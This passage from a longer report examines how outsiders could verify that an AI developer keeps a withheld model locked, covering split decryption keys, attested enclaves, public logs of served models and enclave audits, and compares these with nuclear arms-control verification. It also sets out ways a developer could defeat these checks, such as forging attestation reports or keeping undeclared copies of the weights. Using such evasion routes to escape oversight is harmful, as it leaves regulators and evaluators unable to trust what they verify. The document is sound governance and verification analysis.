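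The standard way to divide a key is secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. The key is the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each party receives one other point on the curve. Any three points determine the parabola, and therefore the key, but many parabolas pass through any two.

Suppose the secret is 7. The software picks two random numbers, say 4 and 2, and forms the curve 7 + 4*x* + 2*x*². To keep the curve's values in a fixed range, it divides each one by 17 and keeps only the remainder.

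| Holder | *x* | 7 + 4*x* + 2*x*² | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's safety team | 1 | 13 | 13 |
| Developer's board | 2 | 23 | 6 |
| Outside evaluator | 3 | 37 | 3 |
| Regulator | 4 | 55 | 4 |
| Second outside evaluator | 5 | 77 | 9 |

Any three holders can recover the secret. For the first three, the formula is three times the first share, minus three times the second, plus the third:

3 × 13 − 3 × 6 + 3 = 24,

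and 24 divided by 17 leaves a remainder of 7. Other groups of three use different multipliers but get the same answer.

The two holders inside the company can't do this alone. They can calculate 3 × 13 − 3 × 6 = 21, but they still have to add the third share, which could be any number from 0 to 16. Each possibility gives a different secret, so they learn nothing from their two shares about which of the 17 possible secrets is right. Real systems use the same method with a much larger prime number instead of 17.

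If the developer held three of the five key shares, it could decrypt the model whenever it liked. With two, it needs at least one outsider. But under the split in the table, the three outsiders could also reconstruct the key without the developer, and they could steal the model if they obtained the encrypted file. The developer can prevent this by encrypting the weights twice, once with the shared key and once with a key only it holds.

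Whoever creates the shared key could secretly keep a copy. To prevent this, the parties could have an enclave create the key, distribute the shares and erase the original, or they could use a protocol in which they generate the shares jointly and nobody ever sees the whole key.

### Opening a locked model for research

If the holders combined their shares on an ordinary computer, its owner could copy the key and never need their permission again. They should therefore send their shares only to an enclave whose attestation report they have checked. Companies already use a similar sequence to protect models on rented computers. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a system that releases the key only after attestation succeeds and decrypts the weights only in the enclave's protected memory.

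Attestation suits this job well because the key holders only need to know what is running on the machine that will receive the key, not what every machine in the company is doing.

OpenAI's researchers, for example, would ask the key holders to approve a session on named machines to investigate a locked GPT-6.1 Astra. The approved software could accept requests only from the researchers' accounts and encrypt any retrained version under the same lock. It could also stop after a week unless the key holders renewed their permission. Petrie and colleagues consider expiring permission the only reliable kind of remote off switch, because a machine's owner can always block a shutdown command.

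To launch the model, the company would need approval for different software connected to customers. The outside holders would see that request before the launch, and each could refuse it. A verifier could also read the record of past approvals to see how often the company had opened the model and why.

The lock also has weaknesses. Researchers could train another model on the answers they take out of the enclave, unless the software limits how many they can take. If three of the five holders lost their shares, nobody could ever open the model. The holders could also give in to pressure from the company, especially if it had chosen them.

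Developers' main objection would be that a lock gives outsiders a veto over a very expensive asset. One answer is to give the lock an end date. Petrie and colleagues describe "binding commitments", in which a chip's owner accepts a rule for a fixed time and can't cancel it early. A developer that promised to withhold a model for six months could let the lock expire at the end of that period.

### Why the lock has to come first

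Locking or deleting one copy of a model leaves any others untouched. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra so close to launch that readable copies were probably already on test machines and perhaps on production servers. OpenAI could have locked one copy in front of witnesses and kept another on an undeclared drive, and the outside key holders would have had no way of knowing.

To rule this out, the developer has to lock the weights before a readable copy exists outside protected hardware. The training software would run in enclaves and encrypt every checkpoint under the shared key before saving it. The base model would need a lock too, because the developer could otherwise rebuild the withheld model from it. Safety testers and engineers would have to work with the model inside enclaves from the start.

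But developers usually decide to withhold a model after testing it. They would therefore have to lock every flagship model from the start of training, including those they expected to sell, and accept the loss of speed each time. A developer might do so because the lock also protects the weights from theft.

A lock that the developer adds later is still useful. If the developer also deletes the other copies it knows about, it can't quietly reverse its decision after a change of management or strategy. But the lock is strong evidence only if the verifier already believes that the developer declared every copy.

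### Public logs of served models

Another approach leaves the stored weights alone and makes them hard to serve secretly. The best working example is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests from iPhones and other Apple devices. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that the company publishes measurements of all the software on these servers in an append-only log. A user's device encrypts each request so that only servers whose attested software matches the log can read it. If Apple put unlisted software on a server, customers' devices would not send requests to it.

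Apple also publishes the software itself within 90 days of logging it, so that researchers can look for flaws. SecurityWeek's *Apple Opens Private Cloud Compute for Public Security Inspection* reported that Apple released a virtual research lab for this purpose. Google has built a comparable system, Private AI Compute. *OpenPcc* (2026) criticises both for depending on proprietary hardware and closed ecosystems, and demonstrates an open alternative that runs a small Llama model on commercially available chips.

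An AI developer could run a similar log in which each entry gave the hashes of the serving software and the model's weights. The ChatGPT app, for example, would then connect only to servers running a listed model. If the registered hash of a withheld model appeared in the log, anyone could see that the developer was about to break its promise. The log would also keep a permanent record of small trials with real customers, unlike the Codex logs, from which an entry for GPT-5.6 soon vanished.

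A compressed or retrained version would have a new hash, so each entry would also have to name the model's parent, as in a register of checkpoints. An evaluator would have to confirm that parentage.

A log like Apple's also reveals a release but not the preparation for it, because the developer could add the entry a minute before launch. If customers' apps accepted a new model only after its entry had been public for 14 days, everyone would have two weeks' warning. Developers could still fix urgent security flaws quickly if this waiting period applied only to new weights.

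The arrangement depends on customers' software checking the log. Apple controls both the devices and the servers, but many of OpenAI's customers write their own programs to connect to its models. A partner company that had agreed to a secret trial could leave out the check. A log of served models also wouldn't record a model that the developer published for download.

### Audits inside enclaves

Enclaves have already let outsiders test models that they weren't allowed to see. In 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined ran such a trial, which took less than two hours once the model and data were in place, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). The trial used GPT-2, a 2019 model, and only five rows of test data.

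In 2026, Google DeepMind ran a more realistic pilot, which Isaac, Messing and Lum announced on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. Google loaded the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite into an enclave on one H100 chip. The auditing institute AVERI supplied secret questions from the testing organisation MLCommons on subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute supplied its own. The setup was meant to hide the questions from Google and the weights from the evaluators.

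Each side also wanted to keep some of its code secret, which makes it harder to approve the software in advance. Trask and colleagues solve this by letting a party hide parts of its code if the enclave can confirm that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list. The list would include ordinary mathematical operations but exclude anything that could send data out.

The pilot could apply this method only in part. Gemini relied on Google's own functions, and replacing them would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted that nobody outside Google could inspect some of the code. The pilot also used Google's services to sign and verify the attestation report, and outsiders could not independently rebuild the exact operating system. AVERI's confidence therefore depended partly on trusting Google. Trask and colleagues found that the biggest obstacle was the time people spent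 on legal agreements and code review, and that computing costs were a smaller problem.

Other researchers want evaluators to see what happens inside a model as well as its answers. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes an enclave with a standard interface that lets evaluators examine internal signals but not the raw weights, and controls what they can take away. It describes the underlying hardware as ready for production, but the interface is still a design and has to be built and tested.

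Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has tested some of these ideas on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, using eight Nvidia H200s. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), whose company, Tinfoil, supplied the platform, report the figures in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. Protection slowed ordinary use of the model by about 7%. The slowdown was about 33% with tools attached for examining the model's internal workings, mainly because the tools forced the software to send instructions one at a time. An evaluator could easily tolerate that for a short audit.

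None of these pilots checked whether a developer was preparing a release. Their methods would be most useful once a developer wanted to release a repaired model, because an evaluator could compare it with the withheld one without revealing the test questions or seeing either model's weights.

### When the developer owns the machines

Researchers with physical access to the machines have broken the protections of commercial secure hardware. This matters less to a typical cloud customer, whose provider has little reason to attack its own equipment. Trask and colleagues assume in their guarantees that the company running the computers and the chip's manufacturer will not conspire against the user. A verifier checking a withheld model is in a worse position, because the company it suspects owns the machines and employs skilled engineers who can work on them in private.

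Experts differ on how well the hardware resists such an owner. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes memory encryption as a defence even against physical attacks, if the user trusts the hardware vendor. But the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) finds that vendors have moved towards designs that limit the loss of speed by giving up resistance to physical attacks. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, similarly judged in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the technology makes attacks harder but is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who carries out targeted, active attacks.

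It is safer for a verifier to adopt the more pessimistic view. A developer that extracted the signing key from one chip could produce false reports that looked genuine. It could then run the withheld model on a machine that appeared to be doing something else, or persuade the key holders to unlock the weights for a machine it could secretly read.

The key holders can reduce this risk by approving only a few individually identified machines kept in a guarded room. This might involve precautions like Apple's. Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing the server and switching on a tamper sensor, then checks the server again when it reaches the data centre. An outside observer monitors the process. Petrie and colleagues suggest that early versions of their system could rely on locks, seals and cameras, and that later enclosures should erase their keys if anyone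 tries to open them. Guarding 20 servers this way is practical, but guarding the 12,500 needed to supply receipts for a whole fleet would be much harder.

The verifier could also insist that the locked model stay in a building the developer doesn't control. This would be especially useful with a company like Google, which designs AI chips, runs a cloud service and develops models, so the operator and the manufacturer may be the same company.

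Imperfect hardware may be good enough for a regulator dealing with an ordinary company. A manager can reverse a decision to withhold a model with one email, but defeating a lock would require engineers who knew they were forging evidence, and any of them could report it. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, considers today's confidential computing probably adequate for commercial models. He would not rely on it against the United States or China, because it was not designed to withstand a determined attack by a great power. He suggests that governments checking each other use a highly secure data centre that both sides oversee.

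## Nuclear weapons: checking whether existing warheads are being readied

Like a withheld model, a nuclear warhead in storage already exists, so its owner only has to get it ready. Since the Cold War, governments have tried to detect such preparations mainly by watching delivery vehicles, the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry warheads. But the United States and Russia once tried to reassure each other with only a promise.

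### The pledge to stop aiming missiles

On 14 January 1994, Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced that they would order the "detargeting" of their strategic (long-range) nuclear missiles by 30 May. Their declaration, printed in govinfo's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1994), said the two countries would stop treating each other as adversaries in the day-to-day operation of their nuclear forces.

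Both militaries carried out the pledge by changing missile settings. According to the Federation of American Scientists, three of the four American missile types then held no target data. The fourth, the Minuteman III, had an older computer that needed a constant reference point, so the Air Force aimed it at the open ocean. Bruce Blair, a former US Air Force officer, told Congress in *Russian Nuclear Policy and the Status of Detargeting* (1997) that Russia had set its missiles to a "zero flight plan" but left their wartime targets in memory. He said one order from Moscow could re-aim them all in ten seconds.

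Neither country could check whether the other had detargeted its missiles. Satellites can't photograph a changed setting inside a missile's computer, and no military would let a rival read the computer. The US defence secretary, William Perry, admitted in a 1996 letter that "there are no procedures to verify detargeting" (quoted in Weldon, 1997, *Opening Statement of the Honorable Curt Weldon*). President Clinton nevertheless kept telling Americans that no Russian missiles were pointed at their children. A congressman quoted in the Congressional Record (1997) counted 130 such statements.

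According to the Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) 'Detargeting' Pledge* (1997), supporters valued the detargeting pledge as a symbol of better relations and argued that a missile launched by accident would no longer hit a strategic target. Blair agreed that this was true of American missiles, which would fall in the ocean, but said that a Russian missile launched by accident would automatically switch back to its main wartime target.

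Detargeting missiles is the closest nuclear parallel to a promise not to release a model. In both cases the owner keeps the missile or model, changes a setting, and can change it back before anyone notices. The parallel is almost exact when the model is already on production servers, because releasing it may require only a change of permissions. Removing the model's routing entry protects against accidental release, as long as no automatic system restores the old settings after a fault. Because a routing table is much less sensitive than a list of nuclear targets, a developer can also let an inspector read the setting, which neither military would do.

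In May 1997 Yeltsin unexpectedly announced that Russia would remove the warheads from missiles aimed at NATO countries. His aides quickly explained that he had meant only detargeting. Removing the warheads would have been a far bigger step, because putting them back takes weeks.

### Adding hours, days or weeks

De-alerting means increasing the time needed to prepare a weapon for launch. Its advocates mainly wanted to prevent mistaken launches. In January 1995 Russian radar operators detected a rocket off Norway that was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Officers activated Yeltsin's "nuclear briefcase" before they worked out, after about eight minutes, that the rocket posed no threat. De-alerting also delays a deliberate launch, which may give a rival time to notice the preparations.

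*Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel, 1997) described several ways to make missiles slower to launch. Maintenance crews could pin open the switch that lets a missile's engine ignite, so that someone would have to enter every silo to undo it. They could also remove the device that opens a silo's massive lid, so that the owner would need a large crane to open it. Many American submarines already travelled to their launch stations in a state of reduced readiness that took the crew about 18 hours to reverse. Blair's *De-alerting Strategic Forces* later estimated the delays from several larger schemes. The table compares some of these measures with their nearest equivalents for a withheld model, with rough estimates for the model.

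| Change to the weapons | Time to reverse | Nearest change to a withheld model | Time to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the missiles' targets | Seconds to minutes | Promise not to release a model on production servers | Minutes |
| Set a safety switch in each silo and leave a launch part off submarines | About 24 hours for most of the force | Remove routing entries and engineers' permission to restore them | Minutes to hours |
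| Store warheads in silos or launch tubes next to the missiles | Days to weeks | Move the weights to storage machines without AI chips | Under half an hour for two terabytes |
| Move warheads to central depots | Weeks to months | Put the weights on sealed drives outside the company | Hours to days, or no time if another copy exists |

The nuclear delays are long and visible because people have to move heavy objects. Blair and colleagues expected satellites to detect crews removing warheads, and inspectors to confirm that the missiles were empty. Electronic seals could show remotely whether anyone had replaced a missing part. The 1997 proposal *From Nuclear Deterrence to Mutual Safety* would have kept some warheads in nearby silos partly filled with concrete, so that the silos could not hold a missile.

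Separate storage works much less well for a model than for a warhead. A warhead has to leave the depot to be put back on its missile, but a developer can copy a model's weights to a server while the original file stays sealed. A missile also has little military use without a warhead, whereas a server can run other models, so the presence of AI chips is not a sign that the withheld model is being prepared for release.

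A developer that wanted a delay of weeks would have to destroy finished work, for example by deleting every checkpoint from the later training stages and keeping only the base model. It would then have to repeat those stages before a launch. Deleting the checkpoints is closer to dismantling a warhead than to storing it, and it delays a launch only if no other copy survives.

De-alerting has happened on a large scale. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush took American bombers off alert, along with 450 land-based missiles and the missiles on ten submarines. A week later, Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev ordered the deactivation of more than 500 land-based missiles and six submarines. The United States carried out its steps in only a few days, without waiting for a treaty. A developer could start dismantling its preparations for release on the day it withholds a model, and negotiate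 about inspectors afterwards.

Neither country could easily check the other's submarines at sea. Blair and colleagues proposed a plan that would still have left six American submarines, with up to 576 warheads, undetectable. They saw this as an advantage, because weapons that can survive an attack deter one. A verifier gets no such benefit from an undetectable copy of a withheld model.

### Whether delay calms a crisis or starts a race

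The main objection to de-alerting is that it could make a crisis worse. Suppose two countries each need a day to ready their missiles. If one starts, perhaps only as a precaution, the other has to start too or risk being attacked before its missiles are ready. The US government's 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, quoted by the research group NTI, concluded that lower alert levels could give an adversary "the incentive to attack before 're-alerting' was complete".

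In response to this danger, Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the risk of an accidental launch*, proposed de-alerting missiles in secret. A disabled missile can't be launched by accident, whether or not anyone else knows it is disabled. If neither country revealed which of its missiles were ready, an attacker would have to assume that all of them were, and there would be no visible signal to set off a race.

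Blair replied that the race already exists. The United States and Russia kept about a third of their strategic arsenals ready to launch, and in a crisis both would hurry to ready the rest. He argued that if the disabled weapons were spread across many protected sites, a country would gain little by finishing first. UNIDIR's *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons* (2013) also called the case for high alert circular, since each country's forces are on alert because the other's are. But Blair conceded that the danger grows when a country puts its warheads in a few depots. A handful of hidden weapons could destroy them all, so inspectors would need to account for every warhead.

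The reply is persuasive for weapons that could survive an attack, but weaker for weapons kept in a few vulnerable places, where separate storage is also easiest to verify.

Two AI companies that withheld their models could start a similar race if each could see the other preparing, though the pressure would be commercial and considerably weaker. A company that launches first may win customers, but it can't destroy its rival's model. The rival can take a few days to ask for an explanation, especially if both need weeks to launch. Podvig's secrecy would suit a company that feared only an accidental release, but it would be useless to one that wanted to reassure competitors or regulators, who need to see that the model isn't ready.

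### Two-person rules

Governments also guard against a launch by one of their own officers. In an American missile control centre, two officers have to turn their launch switches at the same moment, and the switches are too far apart for one person to turn both. Most Russian crews cannot fire without codes from the General Staff, the military's central command. Blair and colleagues cited a CIA warning from the 1990s that some submarine crews might be able to launch without the codes.

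A rival can learn very little from these rules about whether a government is preparing to launch, since both officers obey the same chain of command. Russia's General Staff could even fire land-based missiles remotely, without the crews. Blair also doubted that the two-person rule was still adequate against cyberattacks, which might send a launch signal without involving either officer.

For a withheld model, the counterpart to a warhead's safeguards is a split decryption key that can't be used without an outsider's share. The United States and Russia have never given each other that kind of veto. But a split key controls only the encrypted copies of a model, while a warhead's safeguards stay with it wherever it goes.

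### What New START counted

The United States and Russia got much better evidence by counting missiles and bombers. Their New START treaty, in force from February 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also limited missile launchers and bombers, deployed or not, to 800.

Each country declared its forces and updated the figures every six months, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017). Every missile and heavy bomber had a unique identifying number. The two governments notified each other when weapons moved between sites. Neither was allowed to interfere with the satellites the other used to watch it, according to the State Department.

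Inspectors could make 18 visits a year, ten to bases with deployed weapons and eight to sites with only non-deployed ones. At a missile base, they could choose a missile and count its re-entry vehicles, the cones that protect warheads as they fall through the atmosphere. If Russia reported moving a missile from one base to another, American satellites might see the move, the next declaration should list the missile at the second base, and inspectors there could read its number. To hide a missile, Russia would have had to keep all this evidence consistent.

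The system worked well for years. The State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) reports that each side used all 18 of its inspections in 2011. By early 2019 there had been 294 inspections and 17,516 notifications, about six a day, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Despite Obfuscations, New START Data Shows Continued Value Of Treaty*. But Russia complained that it could not confirm that the launchers the United States had converted to other uses were permanently out of nuclear service. The United States replied that the treaty didn't require permanent changes. A developer could give the same answer about a model it had taken off its production servers, unless the agreement specified how hard the change must be to reverse.

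A register of checkpoints could work in much the same way if the developer also told the verifier whenever it moved or copied one. A useful counterpart to the ban on interfering with satellites would be a promise not to disguise the withheld model, for example by testing it on a public site without naming it.

But an identifying number on a missile is more informative than the hash of a file. A missile can be in only one place, so finding two with the same number would prove that someone had cheated, whereas two files with the same hash may be an original and its backup.

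Random inspections were also enough for New START because a few extra warheads would hardly have changed the military balance. If Russia had put too many warheads on 10% of its deployed missiles, inspectors checking one random missile on each of their ten yearly visits to bases would have had a 65% chance of finding a violation within a year and an 88% chance within two. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* accordingly claimed only that the system could detect a "militarily significant" breach. With a withheld model, even one undeclared copy would be a significant breach.

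New START never tracked individual warheads, which are small and easy to hide. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, propose tracking them with a "warhead passport". Whenever a warhead moves or its condition changes, the country that owns it adds a new cryptographic commitment to a chain, along with a mathematical proof that the change obeys the treaty. The other country can later ask to see selected entries. Researchers demonstrated a prototype to the State Department in 2023. The method is similar to keeping a register of cryptographic commitments to an AI model's weights.

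The passport is only as accurate as the owner's records. Perry and Zhukov argue that a government would be reluctant to falsify its internal inventory because it might then lose track of a nuclear weapon. A developer has less reason to worry about an unrecorded copy of a model, since losing track of it wouldn't stop anyone from using the original.

### How the inspections ended

The Arms Control Association (2021) reported that New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and had not restarted by November 2021. In 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. Russia continued to refuse inspections and stopped the required data exchanges, although both Russia and the United States said they were keeping to the limits, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). When the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, neither side had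 inspected the other for nearly six years.

Lewis and Stein (2026, *(Just Like) New START is Over*) mentioned a reported handshake deal to avoid drastic steps for six months. But the White House press secretary said she knew of no agreement to keep the old limits (Tandon, 2026, *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends*). In late September the Kremlin was still complaining that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

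Mackenzie Knight-Boyle of the Federation of American Scientists warned in NDTV's *US And Russia Enter Uncertain Era As Key Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026) that each country might now add hundreds of stored warheads to its missiles for fear that the other was doing so. Two developers could react the same way if inspections of their withheld models stopped. Voluntary access to an AI company can end as abruptly as access to Russia did. But a government, unlike a treaty partner, can pass a law requiring companies in its territory to keep admitting inspectors.

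### Watching the factory gate

The United States and the Soviet Union used a more intensive method under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a whole class of land-based missiles. For 13 years, 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile plant in Votkinsk, Russia, and checked the vehicles that left it. Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, 2026).

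The American inspectors at Votkinsk were looking for the banned SS-20 missile. Votkinsk also assembled a permitted missile, the SS-25, with a very similar first stage, so satellite pictures of the containers were not enough to tell the two apart. Inspectors could ignore any vehicle too small to carry a missile stage. They measured the larger loads, could X-ray them, and could look inside up to eight missile canisters a year.

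Instead of stationing a permanent team at Votkinsk, New START required Russia to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the plant, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains. American satellites could then watch for the missile, and inspectors could look for its number at a base. This was cheaper and less intrusive, but it relied more on Russia to report each missile.

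For a withheld model, the closest counterpart is a network tap at the edge of a data centre, plus guards at its doors. The size limit that made the work at Votkinsk manageable wouldn't help here, because weights can leave on a portable drive or among ordinary network traffic. Gate monitoring is better at detecting a public launch, because serving millions of customers produces a large, continuous flow of answers. It also suits a small, separate cluster with a capped outside link.

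The inspectors would also have to be different. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 33 treaties and found that 95% of the inspection arrangements in two-country treaties used the countries' own inspectors. Treaties with many members were about ten times as likely to use inspectors from an institution. Rival AI companies have reason to prefer an institution's inspectors even when there are only two companies, to protect their trade secrets.

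### Proving that a warhead is real without seeing inside it

If a future treaty limits warheads themselves, a country could hand over a fake for dismantling and keep the real weapon. Inspectors can't open a warhead to check, because its design is secret and could help another country build one. A developer could cheat in a similar way by registering an old checkpoint as its withheld model.

Inspectors can test an object for attributes, such as whether it contains more than an agreed mass of weapons-grade plutonium. A country could pass this test with a lump of plutonium that was not a weapon. Inspectors can instead compare the object with a template, a warhead they already accept as genuine. This method is harder to fool, but the measurements reveal much more about the warhead's design.

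Engineers have tried to keep the measurements secret with an information barrier, a sealed device that analyses the object and shows only a green or red light. But the host might have rigged the light, or the inspector might have hidden a recorder inside. Glaser, Barak and Goldston argued in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that these barriers make inspection equipment more complex and harder for both sides to trust.

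They set out an alternative in Nature, in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). Their physical version of a zero-knowledge proof works by sending neutrons through an object into tubes of gel, where they produce bubbles that inspectors can count. The tubes contain no electronics that either side could tamper with. With illustrative numbers, the procedure goes as follows:

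1. The host and inspector agree that a tube would collect 1,200 bubbles with nothing in the beam. The host privately measures a genuine warhead and finds that only 500 appear at a certain position.
2. The host secretly exposes the tube for that position to neutrons until it contains the missing 700 bubbles. It does the same for every other position, and prepares two full sets of tubes.
3. The inspector chooses at random which set to put behind the trusted reference warhead and which to put behind the object under test.
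4. Both objects go into the beam. Behind a genuine warhead, the tube gains 500 bubbles and ends with about 1,200. So does every other tube, and the inspector sees only a flat pattern that would look the same for any design.
5. If the test object is a fake that lets through enough neutrons for 600 bubbles, the tube ends with about 1,300 and exposes it.

The host could prepare one set of tubes to match the fake, but it would have to guess which set the inspector would put behind the fake. The host has a 50% chance of guessing right once and about a 3% chance of guessing right five times in a row.

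Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested the idea with two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel in place of a warhead. When the test object matched the reference, the counts in the seven tubes differed from the expected count by no more than chance would explain. They then tried four fakes. Three of them, a reversed pattern, an extra steel cube and a missing steel cube, each produced results that a genuine object would give less than once in a quadrillion tests. The fourth, which had aluminium in place of one steel cube, was harder to detect. A genuine object would give a result at least that unusual in 1.3% of tests, so inspectors would want to repeat the test.

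Other physicists have tried to detect substituted material more directly. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) describes a test with gamma rays that particular isotopes absorb and re-emit. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) used simulations to study a similar technique with lower-energy neutrons. None of these tests involved a real warhead.

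All the template methods need a first warhead that the inspector trusts. Philippe and colleagues suggest that the inspector could pick one from a missile in active service, because a country would be taking a great risk if it relied on fakes to deter an attack.

Stored models are easy to compare using hashes, without neutrons or a sealed measuring device. The inspector still needs a first copy that can be trusted to be the withheld model, and the nuclear solution suggests a partial answer. If staff are still using the model, the inspector could choose one of the machines they depend on every day and take the reference hash from there. The company could not substitute a worse model on those machines without disrupting its own work.

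Destroying an authenticated warhead gives inspectors more assurance than deleting a model, because undeclared copies of the model may exist. A country that dismantles a genuine warhead has one fewer, and needs nuclear material and a specialised factory to replace it.

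## Nuclear programmes: judging whether a state is preparing to build a weapon

Governments have had to judge whether a country that could build a nuclear weapon is starting to do so. Japan, for example, keeps about 8.6 tonnes of separated plutonium at home, enough for more than a thousand bombs, yet few people think it is building any. A developer with a withheld model is in a similar position, because it has already done the hardest part of the work and says it will not do the rest.

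### How the IAEA accounts for nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the UN's nuclear watchdog. Countries that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material and let IAEA inspectors confirm that it stays in peaceful use. This system is called safeguards. The agency carries out about 3,000 checks a year across more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues.

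The inspectors' main tool is bookkeeping. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg and ships 80 kg. It should end the year with 520 kg. If inspectors measure 518.5 kg, 1.5 kg is unaccounted for. Somebody may have taken it, but it may also be stuck in the pipes, or the measurements may be slightly wrong. Measurement error is a serious problem at large plants, because an error of 1% at a plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year is 80 kg.

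The IAEA judges how much a discrepancy matters using the "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kg for plutonium, so an error of 80 kg is ten significant quantities. For highly enriched uranium, it is 25 kg of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Uranium-235 makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium and at least 20% of highly enriched uranium.

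Inspectors can't measure everything, so they take samples. In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA gave a high target of 90% and a low target of 20% for the chance that its accounting would detect a diversion, meaning the removal of declared material from peaceful use. Even at 20% per check, 12 independent checks would have a 93% chance of detecting a diversion if the material stayed missing all year.

Between visits, inspectors rely on numbered seals on containers and cameras in storage areas. If the seals are intact and the recordings have no gaps, inspectors don't have to measure everything again. They call this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge".

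A verifier could account for a withheld model's file more precisely than inspectors can account for nuclear material, because a hash has no measurement error. But nuclear accounting works because removing material leaves a shortfall, which a cheating state has to hide, for example by substituting dummy fuel or borrowing material from another plant during an inspection. Copying a model leaves the original file unchanged, so the verifier's accounts would still balance.

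### Searching for what a state has not declared

Bookkeeping can show that a state's declaration is correct, but not that it is complete. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared facilities at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared material in place. After the war they discovered that Iraq had been secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at the same site.

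The IAEA responded in 1997 by adopting the Additional Protocol, a voluntary extra agreement. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including research and manufacturing that involve no nuclear material. Inspectors can also visit undeclared places to resolve questions, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to collect dust. Laboratories can find microscopic uranium particles in the dust and measure how enriched they are.

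If a state has an Additional Protocol in force and the IAEA finds no sign of diversion or of undeclared material or activities, the agency can draw the "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It first did so in 1999. The IAEA will therefore base a positive conclusion on an absence of evidence, but only when it has had the right to look widely.

An equivalent for a withheld model would let inspectors visit the developer's undeclared offices, cloud suppliers and partner companies at short notice. The closest thing to the uranium dust that nuclear inspectors look for is a log, which is less durable because somebody with enough access can delete it.

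### Breakout time and the deadline for detection

Breakout time is how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. It doesn't include building the bomb, which could take months or more. Analysts use breakout time partly because enrichment needs large plants that inspectors can watch, while a small team could design a weapon in an ordinary building. For a withheld AI model, the large, visible stage is training, which is already finished.

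The gap between inspections plus the time needed to respond must be shorter than the breakout time, and the same applies to a model's time to release. If the breakout time is 30 days and inspectors come every ten days, they should see the work by the tenth day, which leaves 20 days to analyse samples, demand an explanation and respond.

The IAEA bases its deadlines on the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn its nuclear material into metal parts for a bomb. The agency assumes that the state has already built the necessary facilities, practised the process and assembled the bomb's other parts. A verifier should make a similarly pessimistic assumption about an AI developer, which already has servers, engineers and customers.

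| Nuclear material | Conversion time | IAEA goal for detecting a diversion | Withheld model with a roughly similar time to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | One month | One withheld shortly before its launch |
| Pure compounds of plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 1–3 weeks | One month | The same |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 1–3 months | Three months | One that needs retraining and retesting |
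| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 3–12 months | One year | Possibly a base model with no behaviour training |

The first row shows a weakness in the IAEA's system. A state could turn stolen metal into bomb parts in ten days, but the agency aims to detect the theft only within a month. The same goal would be too slow for a model two weeks from launch. If the verifier needed three days to examine the evidence and respond, it would have to check at least every 11 days. If the response required a court order, which could take weeks, even daily checks might not leave enough time.

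A model that is already on production servers could be public in hours, a situation with no counterpart in nuclear material. No schedule of visits would give useful warning of its release. The verifier would need an automatic alarm on the routing table, or would have to make the developer undo some of its preparations so that a release would take longer. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran took the second approach. Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium and disconnected many of the centrifuges it used for enrichment. The US government estimated that this lengthened the breakout time from two or three months to about a year.

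The deal later collapsed. By May 2025, the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Iran's breakout time was probably less than a week. At the time, IAEA inspectors were visiting Iranian facilities almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

### South Africa: checking a programme that had ended

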